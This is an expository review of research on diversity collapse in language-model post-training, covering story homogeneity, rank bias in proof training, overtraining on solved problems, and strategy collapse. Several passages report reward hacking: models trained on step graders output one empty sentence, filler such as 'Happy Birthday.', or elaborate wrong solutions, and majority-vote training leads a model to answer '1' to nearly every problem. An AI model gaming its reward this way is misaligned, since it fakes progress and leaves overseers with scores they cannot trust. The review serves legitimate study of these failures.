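Stories written by language models share many details. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined about 20,000 generated stories and found the word "lighthouse" in 51.2% of them, the name "Elias" in 26.5% and the name "Elara" in 13.1%. Nearly all the recurring names, places and professions appeared in the output of every model tested.

A training method that rewards unusual words could remove details such as Elias and his lighthouse from a story without changing the plot. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the Olmo 3 base model and the fully trained Think model, and found that a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

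*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines two deeper features of stories, their emotional arc and type of opening. Both still became less varied in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward signal. For example, if a reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that end in quiet hope, a bonus for rare words would not stop those endings from becoming dominant.

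Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found a related loss of variation within individual stories. They gave the openings of human stories to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, one from each stage of training, and compared the continuations with the originals. In *New Yorker* stories, human writers sometimes stay on a subject for several sentences and then change it abruptly. In the base model's continuations of these stories, the size of the shift from one sentence to the next varied 8% less than in the originals. The gap grew to 15% after supervised training and 22% after the final stage. The continuations also contained more neutral sentences and less surprise, curiosity and conflict.

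Li and colleagues measured how much the stories resembled one another, as well as how even the pace was within each one. Human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing website differ in style. In the final model's continuations, these differences were more than 90% smaller.

### Losses that begin before preference training

In Li and colleagues' comparison, diversity already fell at the first stage, although they also changed the prompt format between the base and supervised models. Zhang and colleagues found a larger early drop in Tulu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. With ordinary prompts for poems, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised training and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model learned from any preference pairs. Verbalized sampling kept diversity near 30% throughout, still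 well below the base model's level.

The supervised data can determine when the loss occurs. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the Think model lost 62% of its base model's diversity during supervised training on reasoning from only two other models. DPO removed another 4%, and the final reward training restored about 4%. The Instruct model was trained on a wider range of sources and lost 38% in supervised training, 23% in DPO and 5% in reward training. The two models finished with similar shares of the original diversity, 38% and 34%, so the broader data mainly delayed the loss.

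*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes collapse to supervised fine-tuning, which shifts a model from the varied text it was first trained on to a much more uniform set of examples. The problem was worse in larger models. Collapse may also spread through the web. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern.net, argues that so much online text now comes from ChatGPT that models trained without RLHF learn to imitate its lack of variety.

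Assistants normally receive each message inside a template, with special markers for the user's and the model's turns. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that these markers make answers to open-ended prompts substantially less varied, even at high temperature. Comparing a base model given plain text with an assistant given a template can therefore lead researchers to blame training for a loss of diversity that the template partly caused.

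Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. Shypula and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, considered only high-quality outputs and found that preference-tuned models were more diverse than models without preference tuning. A base model may produce many different stories, but few that anyone would want to read. In the Olmo study, summaries lost more variety in meaning than any other kind of text, but they also improved. On two sets of news articles, their win rates, as scored by a judging model, rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for Think and Instruct.

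## Proofs and mathematics scored by an exact checker

Human raters may prefer familiar text, and a model trained on their choices can pick up the same preference. A proof checker such as Lean removes this source of bias because it accepts any valid proof, however unusual. But a model trained with a proof checker can still fail to produce rare correct proofs.

### Rare proofs in Lean

He and colleagues began with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had learned to write Lean proofs by imitation. Most of their theorems came from Lean Workbook, a set of about 140,000 problems translated automatically from ordinary mathematical language. A model learns little from problems it can never solve, so they kept about 10,000 that an earlier project had solved through a computationally intensive search. They set aside 200 theorems for testing and made one training pass over about 9,600 others, with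 the model attempting each theorem 32 times. An attempt scored 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise.

On the test theorems, standard GRPO substantially raised pass@k for k up to 16. The advantage shrank as k grew, and at the largest values of k, up to 512 attempts, the starting model solved more theorems than the trained model.

Gains in pass@k come mostly from solutions that the model finds with a probability near 1/k per attempt. Suppose training raises every success rate by a fifth. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 stays at 100%. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

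To find out whether GRPO reinforces such solutions, He and colleagues examined the attempts at the first 800 training theorems. They ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem from most to least probable under the starting model. The uplift rate at rank $j$ is

$$u_j=\frac{\text{number of correct proofs at rank } j \text{ that training made more probable}}{\text{number of correct proofs at rank } j}.$$

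GRPO most often raised the probability of the proofs that were already most probable. It almost never did so for the least probable proofs, even though they had earned the full reward. He and colleagues call this rank bias. They also found it in a toy problem where a small network chooses among 128 actions, so it is not specific to Lean or to language.

The ranking combines two things that make a proof hard to produce, its length and how unusual its ideas are. Long proofs tend to rank low even when each step is ordinary, so the uplift rate cannot show whether training fails to reinforce unusual ideas or just long proofs.

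### Rewarding unlikely proofs

He et al. attribute the bias towards likely outputs to the optimiser rather than the objective. GRPO credits a correct attempt according to the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so doubling a small probability counts as much as doubling a large one, and takes less probability away from other outputs. By this measure, rare proofs should be easier to reinforce. The bias is consistent with the theory of gradient training, in which outputs that are already likely receive larger updates. However, the objective does not counteract the bias, because it does not reward variety.

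Their main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the score of correct proofs that the model already finds easy:

$$r_i=R(x,y_i)\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts and the most probable attempt has rank 0. He et al. set $\beta_{\text{rank}}$ to 0.25, so with 32 attempts a correct proof scores 0.75 if it is the most probable and 0.99 if it is the least probable, while a wrong proof still scores 0.

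When most attempts succeed, correctness no longer determines the direction of every update, contrary to their claim. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct, the group's average score is about 0.84. The dozen most probable correct proofs score below that average, so training makes them less likely. This may explain why the number of distinct proofs fell early in their best run and later recovered, but kept falling in the other runs.

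The other remedy is to update the model several times on each batch. GRPO stops reinforcing an attempt once its probability has risen by a set proportion. Common proofs reach that limit first, so the later updates reinforce the rare ones. Each extra pass adds about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise takes about 190, and training became unstable at four passes.

| Training | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
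|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

These counts cover the 32 attempts at each theorem during training. The best run solved 205 more theorems than standard GRPO, but it also used a second pass and a KL penalty five times as strong. The stronger penalty alone prevented the loss at large k but improved little on the starting model. The two runs with two passes differ by 57 theorems, which is a fairer estimate of the reward's own effect.

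On the test theorems, the unlikeliness reward clearly improved pass@k at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. He et al. then trained a model on 11,000 harder theorems. It proved 88.8% of the test theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version. DeepSeek's version scored highest on miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems, with 51.2%, compared with 50.6% for their model and 49.2% for the starting model.

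### Training on problems already solved

Rank bias concerns different solutions to one problem, while *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines which problems the updates come from in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper defines overtraining as continuing to train on a problem when doing so can no longer raise that problem's contribution to a chosen measure.

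For pass@256 this happens very early. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. The benefit of a small increase in the success rate $p$ is the slope of pass@k,

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1},$$

which falls from 256 when $p$ is zero to practically nothing when $p$ is 1/8. A single success could be luck, so Yuan and colleagues also averaged the slope over the success rates consistent with each result. The average was 8.7 for problems with no successes in 8 attempts and 0.27 for those with one.

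In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems, using an answer key and no KL penalty. The share of problems that the model solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Over the last three-quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

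In separate runs, Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on problems with a particular number of successes. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger drops at higher success rates. Standard GRPO cannot learn from problems with no successes, because it gives every attempt a weight of zero when all the scores in a group are identical. The researchers instead used a rule that makes each wrong attempt less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones that the model has not yet sampled.

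Saturation explains why training on solved problems cannot help pass@256, but not why it does harm. The losses occurred on test problems outside the training set, so they must have spread through the model's shared parameters. Presumably, habits that work on easy problems displace approaches that harder problems need. The group with no successes also includes some problems that the model can sometimes solve. A problem with a 5% success rate yields no successes in 8 attempts two-thirds of the time, although 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

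Yuan and colleagues turned the analysis into a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which samples eight attempts per problem, gives most weight to problems with no successes and skips those with four or more. It also gives correct attempts less weight than wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. Gating reached 75.6% on pass@1 and 96.6% on pass@256. On the two harder benchmarks it kept pass@256 at about the starting level, and on AIME 2025, an American competition, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%. The AIME gain is only three problems out of 30, and each method was run once.

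### Strategy collapse

Yuan and colleagues' model kept its single-attempt accuracy while its coverage shrank. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, instead found that accuracy improved for a long time and then suddenly fell. They saw this in Qwen and Phi models, with GRPO, the related methods DAPO and GSPO, and KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties. They attribute the fall to the models losing the reasoning strategies they need.

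They define a strategy by how attempts respond to training. For attempt $\tau_i$ at problem $Q$, let

$$U_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid Q),\qquad K_{ij}=U_i^{\top}U_j .$$

$U_i$ is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make attempt $i$ more likely. If $K_{ij}$ is positive, reinforcing either attempt $i$ or attempt $j$ also makes the other more likely. Two attempts belong to the same strategy if their $K_{ij}$ is positive and both have nearly the same $K$ values with every other attempt examined. A further condition puts each attempt in exactly one strategy.

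This definition doesn't refer to mathematical content, so Huang and colleagues checked it against human categories. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sort correct answers by solution method. Pairs of answers that used the same method had much higher $K$ values than pairs that used different methods.

Their theory rests on two theorems that are meant to conflict. The concentration theorem states that, while accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, training will very probably move nearly all the probability for a problem onto one strategy. The capacity theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies across $N$ test problems,

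$$|\mathcal S|\ \ge\ c\,m\,N^{P-\gamma},$$

where $P$ is the accuracy, $m$ the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, and $c$ a constant. The term $\gamma$ is the chance that a strategy for one problem gives the correct answer to another. Since training removes strategies and accuracy requires them, Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy must eventually collapse.

In a third theorem, the KL penalty has a fixed strength $\beta$, and the best strategy takes almost all the probability once its reward exceeds the others' by enough. If it starts with 25% of the probability, it passes 99% when its lead reaches $5.7\beta$, or 0.057 for a $\beta$ of 0.01. This follows from the same Gibbs target as in other penalised training. An exact checker gives every correct answer the same score, so a strategy can lead only by succeeding more reliably. Huang and colleagues argue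 that exact ties almost never happen, but the penalty would keep several strategies in use even in a near-tie.

### A warning index and a remedy

Tracking strategies directly during training would be too expensive. Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For $G$ attempts at a problem,

$$\mathrm{MEI}=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert v_i\rVert^2},$$

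where $v_i$ is like $U_i$ but uses the model's output scores instead of its parameters. The index is 1 when the attempts' update directions are unrelated and $G$ when they are identical. From models that had not yet had reward training, the researchers set an alarm threshold of 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. In their GRPO example, MEI crossed the threshold early, then surged shortly before accuracy fell.

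Their remedy, Mesh Learning, starts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing four brief suggestions for each training problem, such as substitution or symmetric polynomials, without any calculations. The model makes separate groups of attempts from the different suggestions. A balancing term then compares how much each strategy's correct attempts have gained in log-probability since the start of training. If $d_i$ is the average gain for strategy $i$, the penalty is

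$$\mathcal J_S=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(d_1,\dots,d_m)\big).$$

It is zero when all the strategies have gained equally, so they can all improve together. At test time the model receives no suggestions and proposes its own strategy.

Qwen3-4B trained with Mesh Learning scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method, a difference of about four problems out of 30. On AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the gains were 2 to 5 points. With 128 attempts per problem, its lead on AIME 2026 reached 32.6 points. Adding the suggestions to GRPO without the balancing term left accuracy on AIME 2026 at 43.3%, so the balancing term seems to matter.

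### Do the theorems explain the drop?

The practical results are stronger than the theory. The capacity theorem counts the strategies for each problem separately, so a fully collapsed model, with exactly one strategy per problem, still has 500 strategies on a 500-problem test. This is well above the bound, which requires only about 185 strategies for 80% accuracy if each problem started with four equally likely strategies and $\gamma$ is near zero. Similarly, a student who tackles each problem in only one way can still get most of them right.

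The two proofs also give conflicting estimates of how quickly training changes a model. With a learning rate of one in a million and answers of 1,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, the concentration proof implies that one strategy takes over within about a dozen updates, while the capacity proof implies that no answer's probability changes by more than about 0.1% over 1,000 updates. The estimates differ because $U_i$ grows with the length of the answer, which the concentration proof includes in its estimate of training speed and the capacity proof leaves out. The theorems would therefore conflict even if accuracy never changed. Concentration within a dozen updates would also fail to explain why accuracy rises for so long before it drops.

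Ordinary training instability could produce the same pattern. An oversized update can damage a model's ability to write coherent answers, leaving it with mostly bad attempts to learn from. Because training was unstable, He and colleagues had to cut their learning rate to a fifth of the published value. Huang and colleagues kept the other settings identical across the methods they compared, so their results do not show whether smaller updates would have prevented the drop.

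The surge in MEI is consistent with either explanation, because a broken model that repeats itself also produces similar update directions. The early alarm is better evidence of a gradual change, but the change is tiny. With 16 attempts, an MEI of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine of less than 0.001 between update directions. Huang and colleagues also describe GPQA as an exception, because its questions share the same four answer options and concentration there need not cause a collapse. A high MEI therefore does not reliably predict a fall in accuracy.

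A direct test would restrict a healthy model to one strategy per problem, change nothing else, and measure its accuracy. Mesh Learning is inconclusive because its balancing term might prevent the drop simply by making training steadier.

### The sharpening dispute

Much of the debate about what this training adds goes back to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that starting models caught up with their trained versions when both had enough attempts. They concluded that current methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already reach, by sharpening its existing distribution rather than adding new abilities. The standard GRPO run on Lean proofs by He and colleagues shows the same pattern.

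Others soon took the opposite view. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

Yuan and colleagues object that a fall in total coverage can hide new solutions. They tested the starting model and the fully trained model on 976 problems from three benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the starting model had failed to solve. It also failed on 152 of the 711 that the starting model had solved.

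Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a problem's success rate stayed the same and only one attempt succeeded across both tests, that success would fall in the later test half the time. Five successes would all fall there only 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had at least five correct attempts, compared with 32 of the 152 lost problems. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for new abilities. The gains were larger earlier in training. After two passes, the model had solved 70 of the 265 problems, but it lost many of them again in later training.

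In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the sharpening account more directly. Their GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.3% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for the starting model. They tried to reproduce the gains from reward training by sharpening the starting model's distribution, approximately sampling answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This recovered 18% of the gain on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME, partly because more answers became repetitive or ended without a result.

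This is evidence against sharpening only in a narrow sense. Raising probabilities to a power favours common answers whether or not they are correct, while reward training uses the answer key to favour correct ones. Reward training could teach a model to prefer correct answers it could already produce, without giving it any new ability, and raising probabilities to a power would not reproduce that improvement.

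In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated answers with the starting model but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to open with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices, mainly ordinary changes of wording, along with some pauses to check a result. Simple rules could not reproduce these choices, and forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of position cut accuracy to 4.5%.

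| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The figures come from a separate, larger run. With 256 attempts, the trained model no longer had a lead over the starting model, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the hybrid solved 6 points more. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole answer, at a matched pass@1, gave only 61.5%. Useful decisions learned in training can therefore be kept without much of the loss of variety that came with them. The hybrid's lead is statistically clear over the trained model, but not quite over the starting model. The hybrid also needs both models to run at every token.

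Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new reasoning paths. Pass@k cannot show whether it did, because a starting model that fails every attempt might still be able to produce a solution. Checking only final answers can also make a model look more capable than it is, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model given 256 attempts can occasionally be right by luck.

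As of late 2026, the evidence supports a narrower version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Standard training often improves the first few attempts but reduces coverage, and this tradeoff comes from particular training methods rather than from exact checkers. He and colleagues' model, trained with the unlikeliness reward, did better than its starting model even at large k. These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they cannot show how much new ability larger models gain from much longer training.

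## Reasoning scored by a step grader or by agreement

An exact checker needs a known answer or a formally stated theorem, and most questions have neither. One substitute is a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution. Another is agreement, which rewards an answer if most of the model's own attempts reach it. Training with either substitute can produce a model that gives the same useless reply to every question.

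### A grader that penalises wrong steps

Process reward models usually learn from solutions in which people have marked each step as right or wrong. Training a generator with such a model then requires combining the step scores into one reward. If each score rates whether a step is correct, the reward is often the lowest score, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, the reward can be the last step's score.

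In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested one grader of each type. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. They used the grader's score as the only reward and tracked accuracy separately.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which checks for errors, as the grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model had learned to reply to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

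That sentence contains no mathematics, so it contains no mistakes. Adding a step can lower the minimum score but never raise it. If each step of a real solution has a 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-step solution is free of errors only 60% of the time, whereas the empty opening always is. The model could also have raised its reward by making fewer mistakes, but unlike leaving out the mathematics, that takes mathematical skill.

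The same sentence could score well on every problem because the grader's scores depended little on the question. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question from existing solutions, the average score fell by only 0.07.

The same grader had withstood a different attack, in which a program searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. That attack raised the other grader's average score on unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92 (the other grader was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B). The first grader probably resisted because inserted tokens leave the wrong step in place, and that step sets the minimum score. A model in training can avoid that low score by omitting the step.

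### A grader that rewards elaborate text

Skywork estimates the chance of success. Under this grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model wrote elaborate wrong solutions and its accuracy never exceeded 4%.

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from style by having another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 competition, the starting model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained model's score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of the 0.395 gain. The other 57% remained, but accuracy was near zero, so it is hardly evidence of better reasoning. It could reflect features that rewording preserves, such as the number of steps.

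These problems were far too hard for the model, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. The experiment shows what training exploits in that situation. A grader may do better on problems the model can sometimes solve.

The Skywork result shows that proxies do not always favour simple outputs. The scoring rule probably explains it. A bare opening line gives little evidence about whether an attempt at a hard problem will succeed, so it should get a low estimate. To score well, the text has to look like a nearly finished solution.

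Elaborate text can still be easier to produce than better reasoning, as Wang and colleagues argue. Tiwari and colleagues did not report how likely the starting model was to produce the elaborate solutions, so their experiment cannot show whether training favoured text that was already likely.

Length can also grow without any gain in content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. When the reward also measured precision, the model eventually wrote very long responses that repeated identical critiques.

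### Delaying the collapse

The method of combining step scores affects how soon training fails. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, first added the scores, and training collapsed after 25 steps. Opening thoughts scored well and solution steps were sometimes wrong, so the sum rewarded the model for writing thoughts without solving anything. Using the lowest step score instead kept training stable until about step 270, when the model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for an empty remark cannot reflect the lack of a solution after it.

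Cheng and colleagues prevented this in their main run by adding answer-key rewards for a tenth of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% when trained with the answer key alone. Nearly all of the difference came from one test, AMC23.

The remedy is unreliable. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used the same training framework and mixture of rewards with a grader they had trained on human labels. Every model they tried still collapsed, and one collapsed sooner with the answer key than without it.

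Their main experiment compared this grader with a second one, built from the same language model and the same set of solutions. The second grader used no labels and learned from the probability that the language model gave to each step being right. Under the human-labelled grader, Qwen2.5-7B was writing empty replies by about the 30th update. Under the label-free grader, it started writing one correct opening step and stopping after about the 100th update. For the equation $|2n-7|=3$, for example, it stated only the two possible cases. These fragments scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

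Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third grader using the first grader's training method and labels produced by the second. The model now wrote its whole solution as a single long step. The type of failure therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the grader learns from them. Two models specialised in mathematics completed training under the label-free grader with no sign of hacking, and the smaller one finished about 4 points ahead of the same model trained with an answer key.

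### Why agreement favours one answer everywhere

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual form of agreement training. The model attempts a problem several times, a program finds the most common final answer, and every attempt with that answer earns the reward. The majority answer is typically more accurate than a single attempt, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a missing answer key, at least at first.

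The model being trained also produces the votes, so it can raise its reward just by becoming more consistent. Suppose it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the reward is the chance that another attempt gives the same answer. The average reward is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. It rises to 1 if the model always gives the same answer, whether A or B. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) derives a similar result for majority voting, in which the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1 whether or not it is correct.

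More votes do not help when the model usually gets a problem wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for problems with two possible answers. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among $m$ attempts selects the right answer with probability at most $e^{-0.02m}$, which is 28% for 64 attempts and 2% for 200.

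A model rewarded for agreement among its samples can settle on a separate answer for each problem, but giving the same answer to every problem is easier because the model uses one set of parameters for all of them. A change that makes "1" more likely as a final answer makes it more likely on every problem, so "1" wins more votes and training reinforces it again. Learning to solve each problem consistently would require many separate improvements and earn the same reward for perfect agreement.

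Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this outcome in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems, and each attempt could earn 1 point for matching the majority answer and 1 for correct formatting. By the end of training, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. The reward had risen from 1.35 to 1.996 out of 2, while accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

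The reasoning can be sound even when the final answer is wrong. In one example, the model correctly found a curve's two vertical asymptotes, whose $x$-values add up to $-5/3$, but then gave a different number as its final answer.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, saw a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions. A model trained on 64 questions with ten options each mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

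Agreement training sometimes works, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the conditions for success unsettled. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models, which had been trained on a lot of mathematics and science before reward training, could improve in those subjects with rewards derived from their own outputs. Llama models generally could not, even though their outputs stayed more varied, so variety alone did not indicate that a model would learn well.

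### A bonus for rare answers

One way to offset the majority answer's advantage is to add a bonus for uncommon answers. Hwang and Hwang worked out how large the bonus has to be. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree, and the majority answer receives a reward of 1 while the other answer receives 0. If an answer that appears $N$ times also receives $-c\log(N/8)$, the rare answer's bonus exceeds the common one's by $c\log 7$, or $1.95c$. The rare answer then has the higher total reward only if $c$ is above 0.51.

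They tested this on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked ended with nearly all attempts giving one answer, compared with at most 2% with $c=0.6$. The same bonus failed when they added it after GRPO had divided the rewards by their standard deviation. In the example above, that division triples the majority's lead but leaves the bonus unchanged.

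The bonus treats all answers alike, so it can keep the right one available but can't identify it. It preserved coverage, with the model solving 71.0% of the problems in 32 attempts compared with 56.1% without the bonus, but it lowered single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a step grader chose among 32 attempts, the bonus raised accuracy from 52.6% to 56.9%, but the untrained model reached 60.3%.

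### Hiding the answer from the update

Ye and colleagues propose a different remedy. They argue that collapse happens because the final answer determines the reward and training then directly raises the probability of that answer's tokens. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO, still bases the reward on the answer but trains only on the tokens of the reasoning and formatting around it.

They also change the reward in two ways. Each attempt's reward is the share of answers that match its own, instead of all or nothing. To estimate that share better, the model also gives a short final answer after reading each pair of its own solutions. With eight attempts, this adds 56 answers to the original eight and takes little extra compute.

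The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other skills, followed by average pass@k on five mathematics tests, with k between 4 and 16. All figures are percentages.

| | Starting model | Answer key | Majority vote | Outcome-masked GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Accuracy: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
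| Accuracy: Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 43.3 |
| Pass@k: Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.6 | 55.4 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| Pass@k: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 46.3 |
| Pass@k: Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.1 |

The new method nearly matched training with an answer key, and on Llama it avoided the loss of coverage that majority voting caused. The comparison overstates how well majority voting performed, because Ye and colleagues reported the best saved version of runs that later collapsed.

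Removing only the mask lowered accuracy by just 0.5 to 1.1 points, but the collapse returned, so the mask's main benefit is stability. With the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting peaked at 79.8% on a validation set and then fell to 75.1%, while the masked version finished at 80.3%.

### Does the theorem follow?

Ye and colleagues also present a theorem that masking prevents the model from settling on one answer for every problem and forces it to improve its reasoning instead. In the proof, they note that the reward can no longer act directly on the answer tokens, so it has to act through the reasoning. They then argue that corrupting the reasoning would incur too large a KL penalty, because the penalty adds up over tokens and would grow in proportion to the length of the solution.

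That last claim assumes that a collapsed model changes a fixed fraction of its reasoning tokens. But the model could reason as before and add "so the answer is 1" just before the final answer, which changes only a few tokens however long the solution is.

The KL penalty for collapsing onto one answer has a limit that doesn't depend on solution length. Suppose 2% of the starting model's attempts at a problem end in the answer 1, and the trained model produces only those attempts, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $-\log 0.02$, or 3.9, whether the solutions have 100 tokens or 10,000. At the penalty strength Ye and colleagues used, 0.005, this reduces the reward by 0.02. Moving from half the attempts agreeing to all of them would increase it by 0.5. The gain from collapse therefore still far exceeds the penalty, as long as the reasoning largely determines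 the final answer.

The mask also does not completely isolate the answer, because the model uses the same parameters to write a "1" in its reasoning and a "1" as its answer, so an update to one can affect the other. The reward does not depend on correctness either, so reasoning that consistently leads to a wrong answer gets the same reward as reasoning that consistently leads to the right one. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption about how collapse changes the reasoning.

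The case for masking rests on experiments. When Ye and colleagues gave answer tokens a quarter of the usual update, training stayed stable. At half it slowly deteriorated, and at three-quarters it quickly collapsed. Since a small direct update to the answer seems harmless, the mask probably removes the fastest route to collapse rather than every route. The experiments showed no sign of the reasoning itself becoming uniform during ten passes over the data, but much longer runs could still reveal a slower collapse.

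## How to detect that correct outputs have been lost

When a model answers "1" to every problem, its accuracy falls to almost nothing, and anyone with an answer key can see that training has failed. A model that has lost one of its correct methods gives no such sign. Average reward, accuracy and average human ratings all have the form

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of an output and $s(y)$ is the score it gets on its own. If two outputs have the same score, moving probability from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged.

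*Evaluation Blindness* cites a case from Pandey's 2026 study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Comparing several outputs could have revealed this drop, but the hard part is deciding what to compare.

### The effective number of correct modes

Yu and colleagues define collapse using correct outputs only. Let $q(z)$ be the share of a problem's correct outputs that belong to mode $z$. The effective number of modes is

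$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_z q(z)\log q(z)\Big),$$

the exponential of the entropy of those shares. If $n$ modes are equally common, it equals $n$. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, which gives 2.80 effective modes. Shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.12. A model that moved from the first set of shares to the second would have kept 40% of its effective modes, although all three methods still appear.

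The calculation excludes errors, so removing them does not change the effective number. In the earlier example with methods A and B, it stays at 1.65 after ordinary learning because A keeps its four-to-one lead over B, but it falls to 1 after diversity collapse.

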